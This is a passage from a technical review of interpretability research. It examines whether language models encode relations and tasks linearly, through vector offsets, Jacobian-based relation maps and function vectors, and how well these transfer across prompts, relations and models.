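where $\mathrm{vec}$ writes a matrix out as one long vector. Without the roles, "the doctor will see the lawyer" and "the lawyer will see the doctor" would have the same activation.

Now replace the subject "doctor" with "lawyer". Everything else cancels, and the offset is

$$h_{\text{lawyer}} - h_{\text{doctor}} = W \, \mathrm{vec}\big((f_{\text{lawyer}} - f_{\text{doctor}}) \, r_{\text{subject}}^\top\big)$$

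This formula doesn't include the verb or the object, so the offset is the same whether the doctor sees the chef or helps the student, and the four sentences form a parallelogram.

However, the offset depends on the word's role. If "lawyer" replaces "doctor" as the object, the formula uses $r_{\text{object}}$ instead of $r_{\text{subject}}$. Before multiplication by $W$, the cosine between the two offsets equals the cosine between the two role vectors, so an offset learned on subjects may be useless for objects.

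The derivation also covers only one word swap at a time. Actor:actress and waiter:waitress would share an offset only if their filler vectors formed a parallelogram, which the derivation does not require. It therefore explains how an offset can transfer to new sentences, but not whether the man–woman offset works for "king".

The paper tested the account on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. In ModernBERT, an embedding model that turns a whole sentence into one vector, the offsets for the same change of subject had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, compared with about 0.3 for word2vec's offsets for grammatical endings. The formula explained at least 90% of the variance in three embedding models and 64% to 74% in three large language models, for which the paper used the final-layer activation at the full stop.

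In small networks trained to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, the analogy method ranked the right sequence first 99.2% of the time, even though the input sequences were allowed as answers. When input words were allowed as answers in word2vec, the method nearly always returned one of them.

In a harder test, seven occupations never appeared as subjects in the sentences used to fit the formula, and seven others never appeared as objects. Averaged over the three embedding models, the formula still explained 95% of the variance in sentences with these missing combinations of word and role, compared with 97% in other sentences. The 95% figure overstates how well the formula predicts the new combination itself, because the other words in each sentence also contribute to it.

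The fitted formula also yields a probe for the subject and one for the object, using the same filler vectors and no further training. In ModernBERT, the subject probe was right 90% of the time and the object probe 92%. In EmbeddingGemma, another embedding model, both were right at least 99.8% of the time. So even if an offset doesn't carry over directly from subjects to objects, the subject and object offsets can be related in a known way. However, all of these sentences follow one template, and roles in ordinary text vary far more.

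### One change of prompt and a thousand words

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) instead kept the word fixed and changed the context. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept:", and into five others that drew attention to the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. For each word, they calculated a displacement by subtracting its activation in the neutral prompt from its activation in one of the others. If that other prompt simply added the same vector to every word's activation, the displacement would be identical for all words.

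Hu and colleagues measured how much the displacements varied at three depths in four base models (models trained only to predict text), each from a different family. The typical angle between a word's displacement and the average direction was between 38 and 50 degrees. The leading direction of variation around that average explained only 7% to 15% of the variation.

An angle of 38 to 50 degrees corresponds to a cosine of about 0.65 to 0.8, so the displacements have much in common. Assuming they are equally long, their average direction accounts for very roughly half of their squared length. A single average shift therefore moves most words in broadly the right direction but misses much of each word's own movement. The figure of 7% to 15% concerns the other half of the squared length, which is spread over many directions, so adding one more direction would recover little of it.

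Part of the average shift may also come from the wording of the prompts. Each of the five prompts had only one version, so the experiment can't separate the effect of thinking about feelings from the effect of the particular sentence used.

Concrete words such as "carpet" deviated less from the average direction than abstract words such as "belief", with rank correlations between -0.21 and -0.41 across models and depths. Words in crowded regions of word2vec space, where many words have similar vectors, moved a shorter distance (-0.22 to -0.32). These modest correlations leave most of the differences between words unexplained, but they suggest that an average shift will tend to fit concrete words better than abstract ones.

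Hu and colleagues then tested whether one model's displacements could predict another's. They used Qwen2.5-7B as the source and models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families as targets, and held out 20% of the words. For each held-out word $w$, they calculated the cosine $s_j$ between its displacement and that of every other word $w_j$ in the source model. They used these cosines to weight the displacements $\phi$ in the target model:

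$$\hat{\phi}_{\text{target}}(w) = \frac{\sum_j s_j \, \phi_{\text{target}}(w_j)}{\sum_j |s_j|}$$

For example, if "grief" moves like "sorrow" in Qwen, the method predicts that it also moves like "sorrow" in Llama. Hu and colleagues scored the predictions by their cosine with the true displacements after subtracting the average displacement, so a good score had to reflect what was specific to each word. The cosines were positive for all three target models at all three depths, and near zero when the weights were shuffled or random vectors replaced the predictions. The rank correlations between predicted and true lengths were also well above zero, and near zero for the two baselines. Separately trained models therefore share some of the remainder, so it isn't just noise.

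However, the method requires data on the held-out word from the source model, under the same change of prompt. It doesn't test whether the displacement of "carpet" predicts that of "grief" within one model, or whether a shift learned from one prompt helps predict the shift for another.

### The same offset in different models

Two papers from September 2026 find more geometry that models share. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared 44 image and language models. Every model has its own coordinates, so they compressed and rescaled each model's vectors, then fitted one rotation (or reflection) for each pair of models. They then compared the offset between two concepts, such as cat and dog, in the two models, using inputs left out of the fitting. The average cosine between these offsets was 0.91 for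 two language models, 0.73 for two image models and 0.49 for a language model and an image model. In a similar comparison of individual captions and photos, untrained networks scored near zero.

The cosine of 0.91 comes from comparing the same two concepts in different models, so it doesn't show whether two different pairs of concepts have parallel offsets in one model. Rotations preserve angles, so if a rotation matched two models perfectly, offsets at right angles in one would also be at right angles in the other. A probe that failed to transfer to a new concept in the first model would then fail in the same way in the second.

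Shang and colleagues also found that, within models, the offset from a general concept to one of its kinds, such as from mammal to dog, had an average cosine of about -0.30 with the offset to another kind, such as from mammal to cat. Both offsets go from general to specific, yet they point in partly opposite directions. This is expected if the kinds of mammal are spread around a common centre, but it means that agreement between models can be high where agreement between concepts is negative.

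In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) compared ten models using many pairs of texts. For each pair, Picozzi measured the distance between a model's next-token probabilities for the two texts, then checked whether other models ranked the pairs in the same order. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88, compared with 0.62 for distances between activations in the middle layers. A probe trained on one model to distinguish eight semantic categories was 66% accurate on the same categories in other models, compared with 72% within a model and 12.5% expected by chance.

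Similarity between models still helps research on transfer, because it makes a result from one model more likely to hold in others. Hu and colleagues found that models with higher scores on the MMLU exam had displacements more similar to those of Qwen2.5-32B, their highest-scoring model (a correlation of 0.78). The correlation between this similarity and model size was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

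Researchers disagree about how far the sharing extends. Shang and colleagues cite recent studies in which evidence for convergence between models weakened under stricter tests, and their own sample doesn't include the largest models. They also found that fine-tuning can change a model's offsets. When they fine-tuned the image model CLIP to classify photos, the cosine similarity between its offsets and the original model's fell from 1.0 to 0.72 in the deep layers. A direction learned before fine-tuning may therefore need to be tested again afterwards.

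## Linear maps for factual relations

In word2vec, offsets worked poorly for facts about the world, but relation maps are more flexible because they combine an offset with a matrix. Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed such maps in the early 2000s to represent relations in neural networks. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues looked for them in trained language models, mainly the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023).

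### Estimating a map from the model's derivative

In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", the subject vector $s$ is the activation at a middle layer for the last token of "Miles Davis". The model predicts "trumpet" from the object vector $o$, which is the last-layer activation at the end of the prompt. The model computes $o$ as a complicated function $F$ of $s$ and the rest of the prompt.

A smooth function looks linear close to any one point. Suppose you change $s$ slightly and record how each entry of $o$ responds. The table of all these responses is the Jacobian $J$, which is the derivative of $F$ and has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns in GPT-J. Near an example subject $s_i$,

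$$F(s) \approx F(s_i) + J_i\,(s - s_i)$$

This is already a relation map, but it comes from one example. Hernandez and colleagues average over eight:

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_i J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_i \big(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big)$$

Each of the eight prompts begins with the other seven pairs as examples, which makes the model more likely to answer with an instrument than with another word that fits the sentence.

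The averaged matrix $W$ underestimates how much $o$ changes from one subject to the next, so the final map multiplies it by a constant $\beta$, giving $o \approx \beta W s + b$. For GPT-J, $\beta$ is 2.25. With $\beta = 0$, the map gives the same answer for every subject and is right 17% of the time on average. Accuracy rises to 43% with $\beta = 1$ and 59% with $\beta = 2.25$.

These percentages are faithfulness scores, which measure how well a map transfers to new cases of the same relation. Hernandez and colleagues apply the map to subjects not used to estimate it, compare each result with the model's output vectors, and check whether the top token matches the model's own. They test only subjects for which GPT-J answers correctly, and they compare only the first token of the answer.

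Eight examples are enough because each Jacobian gives the response to all 4,096 input dimensions. Hernandez and colleagues also fitted a linear regression to eight pairs of $s$ and $o$, and it did worse because eight pairs leave the effect of most of those dimensions undetermined.

### Which relations have a faithful map

The test covered 47 relations, including facts, common-sense knowledge, grammar and stereotypes such as the gender of an occupation. Almost half had a faithfulness above 60%. Grammatical relations scored highest, with 98% for comparatives and 95% for past tenses. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara, 2026) reports a similar ranking for GloVe and two newer models on an extended version of BATS. Linear maps fitted inflectional and derivational relations almost perfectly, but encyclopedic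 and lexicographic ones much less well, especially where one word has several correct partners.

Factual relations varied the most. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement on OLMo-3-7B, a newer model with public training data, in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. The table compares some of their results with those for GPT-J.

| Relation | Distinct answers | Faithfulness, GPT-J | Faithfulness, OLMo-3-7B |
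|---|---|---|---|
| Country to largest city | 24 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Person to native language | 30 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Country to currency | 23 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Person to mother | 962 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Person to father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Company to CEO | 287 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

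The columns aren't strictly comparable. Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and $\beta$ for each relation to maximise faithfulness on the same subjects they scored, which inflates their scores, and they kept subjects that the model got wrong. Even so, the same three relations score lowest in both columns.

GPT-J could name the CEOs of dozens of companies, but none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried reproduced more than 6% of those answers. They noticed that the methods did worst on relations whose answers are people or companies, and suggested that a model cannot encode so many possible answers linearly at a single layer. That can't be the whole explanation, since the methods do worse on currencies, which have only 23 answers, than on capitals.

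The maps can also be inverted to edit the model. To change GPT-J's output for Miles Davis's instrument to the guitar, Hernandez and colleagues took the object vector $o'$ from a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and added $W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$ to the activation for Miles Davis. $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$ that ignores the directions in which $W$ has little effect. Edits of this kind produced the intended answer 99% of the time for capitals and 31% for CEOs. So for many relations, the model uses the information that the map extracts.

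There is also some evidence that the maps transfer to new settings. Maps estimated with worked examples did about as well on activations from prompts that contained only the subject. A harder test used prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked the model to complete the sentence a third time. On 11,891 of these prompts, covering many relations, GPT-J gave the true answer 2% of the time, while the relation map gave it 54% of the time when applied to the model's activations for the last mention of the subject.

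### Why a plain offset does worse

Hernandez and colleagues also tried an offset, $o \approx s + b$, with $b$ averaged over the same number of examples. It was clearly less faithful than the full map. We can see the problem by subtracting the prediction for Japan from the one for France:

$$\hat{o}_{\text{France}} - \hat{o}_{\text{Japan}} = s_{\text{France}} - s_{\text{Japan}}$$

Adding an offset leaves the difference between two subjects unchanged, which is a problem for two reasons. First, $s$ comes from a middle layer and $o$ from the last one, and the model may use different directions for the same information at the two layers. A matrix can convert one set of directions into the other. Second, the difference between France and Japan includes their languages, currencies and continents as well as their capitals, and a matrix can keep the part that matters for the relation and discard the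 rest. The conversion is nearly the same for every relation, but the selection is specific to one, so how much a map can transfer to other relations depends on how much its matrix does of each.

### One relation's map on another relation's subjects

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, tested transfer to new concepts directly. They applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and counted how often it gave the right object for that other relation. For example, they applied the landmark-to-country map to dishes and checked whether it gave each dish's country of origin. They trained their maps on the true objects instead of using derivatives, and also scored them against the true objects, so their numbers differ somewhat from those of Hernandez and colleagues.

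On the original 47 relations, most maps worked best on their own relation, but there were exceptions, some with scores above 0.7. Not all of these exceptions involve meaning. For example, the map from a word to its first letter also worked on superlatives, probably because "tallest" and "tall" start with the same token.

Christ and colleagues then built a larger set of 79 relations with deliberate overlaps. When they arranged the scores in a grid, with maps as rows and subjects as columns, blocks of high scores appeared:

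- Three relations that assign a gender to occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics could use each other's maps, with scores around 0.65. The occupation map even did better on characteristics than the characteristics map did.
- Relations whose answer is a country formed another block, although their subjects ranged from landmarks to languages.
- Antonyms of nouns and of adjectives formed a third.
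- A fourth block contained relations such as a theorem and the mathematician it is named after, where the map only has to copy part of the subject.

Scores between blocks were near zero. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract a coarse property of the subject and do not represent a specific relation. On this view, the maps for "is located in" and "is a dish from" do the same thing, which is to extract the country most associated with any given subject.

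The country block supports this better than the gender block, because a map can't do well by luck with dozens of countries to choose from. The gender relations have only two possible answers, so a map that always gave the more common one would score at least 0.5, and 0.65 is not far above that.

The blocks also didn't always match the researchers' expectations. They had grouped all the gender relations together, but these split into two blocks, one for roles such as occupations and one for the names of actors, athletes and scientists. A set of relations about age, such as the young of an animal and the age at which a famous person died, shared nothing.

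### What the matrix shares and what the bias does

The near-zero scores between blocks do not prove that unrelated maps have nothing in common, because Christ and colleagues moved the matrix and the bias vector together. Even if all relations had the same matrix and differed only in their bias, which pushes the output toward capitals, currencies or names, the capital map would never produce a CEO, so its score on the CEO relation would be zero.

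Rohweder and colleagues separated the two parts. They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia and Brazil, and for which OLMo-3-7B gives both cities correctly. They kept the bias of one relation and swapped in the matrix of another:

$$o \approx \beta\, W_{\text{largest city}}\, s + b_{\text{capital}}$$

This map would produce Sydney if the matrix determined the relation and Canberra if the bias did. The table shows how many of the 22 answers matched the relation that the bias came from.

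| Matrix | Capitals | Largest cities |
|---|---|---|
| From the same relation | 12 | 12 |
| From the other city relation | 12 | 8 |
| From the prompt "is known for" | 7 | 4 |
| From a prompt about currency | 6 | 5 |
| None, only the bias | 0 | 0 |

The capital bias with the wrong matrix gave as many capitals as the complete capital map. The bias alone gave none, so the matrix is necessary, but it seems to supply mostly information about the country. Swapping the matrices for sport and playing position also made little difference in a test with 24 athletes. With the swapped matrices, 21 answers were right for each relation, compared with 22 for sport and 19 for position with the original matrices.

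The matrices aren't fully interchangeable, though, since the one from the currency prompt worked about half as well as the originals. The test also covered few cases, and the complete map itself missed 10 of the 22 countries, giving Paris for Morocco and Geneva for Switzerland, for example. Rohweder and colleagues wanted to repeat the test on the father and mother relations, which have the same kind of answer, but those maps almost never produce the right name.

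### Compressing the maps

If the matrices overlap, it should be possible to store many of them in little space. The 47 matrices for GPT-J have about 788 million entries in total. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a single small network that builds each matrix out of shared parts. In its simplest form it amounts to

$$W_r = A\,\Big(\sum_k c_k(r)\, T_k\Big)\,B$$

where $B$ reduces the subject's activation to a short list of numbers, the $T_k$ are a few small matrices, and $A$ expands the result back to full size. All relations share $A$, $B$ and the $T_k$. Only the mixing weights $c_k(r)$ depend on the relation, and the network computes them from a vector that represents the relation's meaning. With 50 numbers for the subject, 50 for the output and eight small matrices, this takes about 460,000 parameters.

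Networks with fewer than a million parameters beat the 47 separate derivative-based maps, which averaged 0.41 faithfulness in this comparison. They also beat separately trained low-rank maps, a more common way to save space. The saving can't come only from near-duplicates like the gender relations, because most of the 47 relations don't belong to any block.

Linear maps fit known pairs more easily than they transfer to new ones. On subjects in the larger dataset that were left out of training, the compressed maps averaged 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always giving a relation's most common answer. They beat that baseline on 49 of the 79 relations and tied on eight.

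### Relations left out of training

The network can also produce a map for a relation it has never seen, because it needs only a vector for the relation to compute the mixing weights. This is a stronger kind of transfer to new concepts than reusing an existing map. Christ and colleagues trained the network on about three quarters of the 79 relations and tested it on the other 20.

The network did better than always giving the most common answer on 15 of the 20 relations. But each relation it succeeded on had a close relative in the training set whose map would have worked just as well. The network had classified the new relation as, say, another country relation and returned the country map. Adding extra layers to process the relation's vector did not help noticeably.

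Another test used an arithmetic dataset of 50 relations, such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 13", most with 100 to 200 examples. The network's maps for unseen relations had an average faithfulness of 0.96 over three random splits, compared with 0.99 for the relations it was trained on. The network could not have scored this high by finding one property of the subject, because a subject such as 13 has a different answer in every relation.

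The arithmetic set has two things that ordinary relations lack. Its relations are densely sampled along a single scale: if "plus 7" is missing, "plus 6" and "plus 8" are usually there. And the right map changes steadily along that scale. Suppose that the model places numbers along a line, so that adding $n$ moves the activation by $n$ steps of a vector $u$. The map for "plus 7" is then exactly the average of its neighbours, because

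$$\frac{6u + 8u}{2} = 7u$$

A similar approach works if the numbers lie on a circle and adding $n$ rotates the activation by $n$ steps. The average of the rotations for 6 and 8 is the rotation for 7, slightly shrunk. The mixing weights in Christ and colleagues' network are a linear function of the relation's vector, so if the vector for "plus 7" lies between those for "plus 6" and "plus 8", the network takes such an average automatically.

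There is no relation halfway between "capital of" and "CEO of". Christ and colleagues suggest that transfer to a wider range of relations would need many more relations in training and a linear structure among their maps, both of which they call strong assumptions. When they replaced the relations' vectors with random ones, the network could still memorise its training examples but did badly on new ones. The good result with the original vectors therefore depends on GPT-J already representing "plus 6" and "plus 7" as similar.

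I consider the arithmetic result interpolation within a family of relations. It shows transfer to new concepts, but it gives little reason to expect a linear map for a relation that doesn't belong to any family.

### Are the failed relations really not linear?

A low score can mean that the model doesn't encode a relation linearly, or that averaging eight derivatives is a poor way to find the map. Two papers from 2026 suggest that the second explanation is correct fairly often.

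Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, studied properties of whole sentences, such as their tense. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B for the tense of a sentence, then trained a linear probe to reproduce the model's answer from the activation for the sentence alone. The probes matched the models' answers closely for tense and for whether a statement is true, with F1 scores (which balance misses against false alarms) of about 0.9 or more. Derivative-based maps did nearly as well only for truth. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on thousands of sentences and only had to choose among a few answers.

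*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theory that a model could store facts about a subject in the subject's vector, rather than in weights that work like a lookup table with an entry for every fact, as is usually assumed. In this theory, the vector for a person is a sum of components for birthplace, occupation, language and so on, and a small network selects the component needed to answer the question. Reading one component out of a sum is a linear operation, so every relation stored this way has a relation map.

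They prove that a one-layer model can store $R$ facts about each of $N$ subjects in this way if its vectors have

$$d = 6R \log_2 N + 1$$

dimensions. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations this is 1,153. Small networks trained on random facts needed only 128, and a linear map could read each relation off the vectors of subjects left out of the fit. When Ravfogel and colleagues fixed the subject vectors at random values, the networks could still learn the same facts, but needed 512 dimensions, and linear maps on the subject vectors did no better than chance. So two networks can know the same facts and only one of them has relation maps.

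In another experiment they froze a trained network, drew a new set of random facts, and rewrote the subject vectors to contain the new answers. The network correctly answered many questions about the new facts without retraining. It had learned how to select a component, and this ability transferred to the new facts. The relations were the same as before, though, so the experiment shows transfer only to new cases. Under the theory, a map for birthplaces should return birthplaces even when the question is about occupations, which fits the near-zero scores between blocks. The theory treats relations as unrelated labels and doesn't explain why landmarks and dishes would share a country component.

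Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for relation maps in five real models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. They used 42 relations with hundreds of subjects each, and trained a map for each relation to predict the output vector of the answer's first token. On new subjects, the maps at the best layer ranked the right token first in the whole vocabulary 58% to 66% of the time for facts about people and 33% to 46% for facts about films. They present this as a correction to Hernandez and colleagues, who had reported a lack of linear encoding for that kind of target.

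This shows that more data reveals linear structure that eight examples miss, but the 42 relations don't include the hardest cases (CEOs, fathers and mothers). Films scored lowest, and that category has the most answers that are people's names, such as those of directors and screenwriters.

### Predicting which relations will be linear

If a relation map extracts an answer already present in the subject's activation, we should be able to predict which relations will have a good map. Rohweder and colleagues tried to do so without using the relation. They put each subject into the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and took the derivative of the model's final activation with respect to the subject's activation, averaged over other subjects of the same type. Applying this matrix to the difference between the activations for, say, France and the other countries gives a ranking of the whole vocabulary.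 They then checked how high the model's answer to the real question ranked.

The answer typically ranked around 7th for capitals and around 32,000th for CEOs. Across the 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B whose subjects are named entities, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that whether a relation is linear depends largely on what information the subject activates in the model, and much less on the relation.

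The exceptions mostly involve the number of possible answers. Few names are known for their gender, yet the map for gender does better than predicted because there are only two possible answers. The maps for fathers and mothers do worse than predicted.

Relations are also more linear if their subjects and objects often appear together in the training text, according to *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025). In Rohweder and colleagues' data, this frequency correlated with faithfulness at 0.46, making it a weaker predictor than the ranking from the neutral prompt. The two explanations are compatible, since a model trained on text that often mentions France and Paris together is likely to associate them.

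The result is less reliable in other models. In the six others that Rohweder and colleagues tested, the correlation ranged from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen3 8B, it rose from 0.34 to 0.66 when they put a line break before the prompt, and a much simpler method, comparing the subject's activation directly with the output vectors, reached 0.79.

The neutral prompt also poorly predicts which individual facts a map will get right. Within a relation, the correlation was typically only 0.24, and for some relations it was negative. Rohweder and colleagues attribute part of this to scoring only the first token. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer to where they studied was just "University", which a map can reproduce without identifying any university. The two relations whose answers are years initially had perfect faithfulness because the first token was a blank space. Including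 those two scores would have lowered the main correlation from 0.74 to 0.42.

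## Function vectors

A function vector specifies a task and leaves the model's later layers to work out the answer, whereas a relation map has to produce the answer itself. Researchers extract function vectors from in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model continues with "dirty", although the prompt never mentions opposites and no training takes place. By the time the model answers, its activations must somehow reflect the task. If they reflect it in the same way however the prompt presents the task, a vector taken from one kind of prompt should work in any other.

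### From examples to a vector

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for a representation of the task in the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Each head adds a vector to the activation at its layer. GPT-J has 448 heads, 16 in each of its 28 layers.

They first ran the model on many prompts with examples of a task $t$, such as antonyms, and recorded the average output $\bar{a}_h^t$ of every head $h$ at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "small" and the model could no longer infer the task. On such a shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$, they replaced the output of one head with its recorded average and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rose:

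$$\text{effect}(h) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\; a_h = \bar{a}_h^t) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

They averaged this effect over many tasks, kept the ten heads with the largest averages, and summed those heads' outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top ten}} \bar{a}_h^t$$

The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of ten attention heads. The same ten heads are used for every task, and only their average outputs change from task to task. Todd and colleagues added this vector to the activation of the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

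Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) independently found a similar vector in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They took the whole activation at the final arrow of a prompt with examples, without selecting heads, and used it to replace the activation at the arrow of a prompt without examples. Across 18 tasks and several models, this kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy the models reached with examples. With neither examples nor the vector, accuracy was 10% to 20%. The vector could even override examples. When the examples changed verbs to the past tense but the vector came from a task with "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

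Function vectors can do things that word-vector offsets cannot. No single offset leads both from "hot" to "cold" and from "cold" to "hot", for the same reason that synonyms have no common offset. Yet adding the antonym vector alone got GPT-J to give the correct antonym 48% of the time. The vectors also stopped working when Todd and colleagues added them in late layers, which suggests that they trigger computation in the layers that follow.

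Part of a function vector resembles the bias of a relation map, which pushes the output toward a kind of word. The country-to-capital vector is closest to the model's output vectors for tokens such as "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that matched each function vector only on its top 100 tokens. With the substitutes, accuracy fell from 83% to 58% for capitals, but from 48% to 5% for antonyms.

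### Early evidence of transfer

The first results suggested that function vectors depend little on the prompts they come from. The table shows accuracy in GPT-J. The first four rows are averages over six tasks, and the last two are for antonyms in ordinary sentences. All scores count only words that the model gets right when it sees ten proper examples.

| Prompt that receives the vector | Without vector | With vector |
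|---|---|---|
| Shuffled examples, original template | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| No examples, original template | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Shuffled examples, 20 new templates | 32.3% | 76.2% |
| No examples, 20 new templates | 6.2% | 40.0% |
| "When I think of the word x, it usually means" | 0.3% | 67.7% |
| "The word x can be understood as a synonym for" | 2.4% | 52.7% |

In the last row, the vector made the model give a word's opposite where the sentence called for a synonym. The larger GPT-NeoX-20B did about as well as GPT-J, but the vectors raised average accuracy without examples from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

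The new templates changed only the words and punctuation around the examples, but accuracy without examples fell from 57.5% to 40.0% and varied a lot. The paper describes the two results as similar.

Todd and colleagues also tried to build vectors for new tasks by addition. Suppose that the prompt lists five countries and the task is to give the capital of the last one. They formed a vector for this task from three others:

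$$v_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{first, capital}} + v_{\text{last, copy}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

This is the king and queen parallelogram with tasks in place of words. Subtracting the vector for copying the first item from the vector for copying the last should leave a vector that switches the task from "first" to "last", and the sum tests whether that switch also works for capitals. The next table compares the sum's accuracy with that of a vector extracted directly from examples of the combined task, and with the model's accuracy when given ten examples.

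| Task on the last item of a list | Ten examples | Direct vector | Sum of three vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Present to past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The sum was more accurate than the direct vector on seven of the eight tasks in the full test, and on three it was also more accurate than giving the model ten examples. The model does well on the past tense from examples, but the sum recovered only a third of that accuracy, and for French it had almost no effect. Todd and colleagues suggest that addition works where one part of the task picks a word from the prompt and another part transforms it, since different mechanisms in the model may handle the two parts.

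### The same relation as a multiple-choice question

Other researchers often took the early results to mean that a function vector represents the relation itself, such as "opposite of". *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested this with seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tenses and plurals. Each relation came in three formats. Two were open-ended, one with examples in English and the other with examples in French or Spanish. The third was multiple choice in English, where the model had to answer with the letter of one of four options. The models tested were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

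Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts, as two unrelated vectors would be. The vectors grouped by question format rather than by relation. In the larger Llama model, the average cosine similarity within a format was 0.90.

The multiple-choice vectors still formed their own group when the model had to write out the chosen word instead of its letter, so the difference between word and letter answers does not fully explain the grouping. Keeping only the heads that ranked among the most important in all three formats did not remove the separation either. The outputs of these heads distinguished the relations within multiple choice, but for any one relation, the multiple-choice outputs were still nearly at right angles to the open-ended ones.

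Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads that do represent a relation the same way across formats. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts. They scored the head by how well these similarities tracked whether the two prompts shared a relation, regardless of format. They call the sum of the top-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector.

These were almost entirely different heads. In every model, the top-five lists for each purpose shared no heads, and the top-20 lists shared between zero and four. The lists overlapped more at lower ranks. In the smaller Llama, which has 1,024 heads, the two top-100 lists shared 28, about three times the number expected by chance.

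To compare the two kinds of vector, the researchers built prompts that mixed two tasks, such as English antonyms and English-to-French translation. Without an added vector, the model usually continued with the translation. For the word "salty", it assigned a probability of 49% to "sa", the beginning of French "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained most when the researchers added an antonym vector to the larger Llama.

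| Vector | Format of the antonym examples | Largest gains, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 |
| Function | Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 |
| Function | Multiple choice, English | "(" +53 |
| Concept | Open-ended, English | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| Concept | Open-ended, French | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Concept | Multiple choice, English | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

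The function vector from French examples pushed the model toward "sucré" and "doux", French words for sweet, so it carried over the language as well as the relation. The vector from multiple-choice examples carried over almost nothing except the opening bracket that comes before the letter of an answer. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. If so, we would expect the vector to contain their format.

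Concept vectors pushed the output toward "sweet" every time. Across relations and models, their effects were generally weaker than those of function vectors when the formats matched, but more consistent when the formats differed. Their effects also depended on the prompt. In a version with Spanish antonyms and Spanish-to-English translations, a concept vector from English examples made the Spanish antonym more likely.

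Concept vectors had very little effect on prompts without examples, so they seem able to strengthen a relation already in the prompt but not to introduce one. Opiełka and colleagues also chose the heads for being stable across the same three formats that they used in the main steering test, so some of the stability follows from the selection. A stricter test would use a format that was not used to choose the heads.

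Despite the near-right angles, the output of function-vector heads in one format can still help the model answer in another. When the researchers replaced a single head's output in a shuffled prompt with its average from a different format, the best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.41 from French to English and by 0.23 from multiple choice to open-ended English, but by only 0.02 from open-ended English to multiple choice. The most effective heads were again largely the function-vector heads and never the concept-vector heads.

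### How much the format changes

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) seems to contradict these results. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each task had eight templates in four styles. The antonym templates included a natural one ("The opposite of x is"), a symbolic one ("antonym(x) ="), a question and a formal statement. Nadaf extracted a vector from each template and applied it to the other seven.

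Vectors transferred as well between styles as between two templates of the same style. In the base Llama, average accuracy was 42.4% within a style and 43.8% across styles. The difference was not significant in any model (all p > 0.30). The slightly higher average across styles suggests that the high p-values don't just reflect a test too weak to find a penalty.

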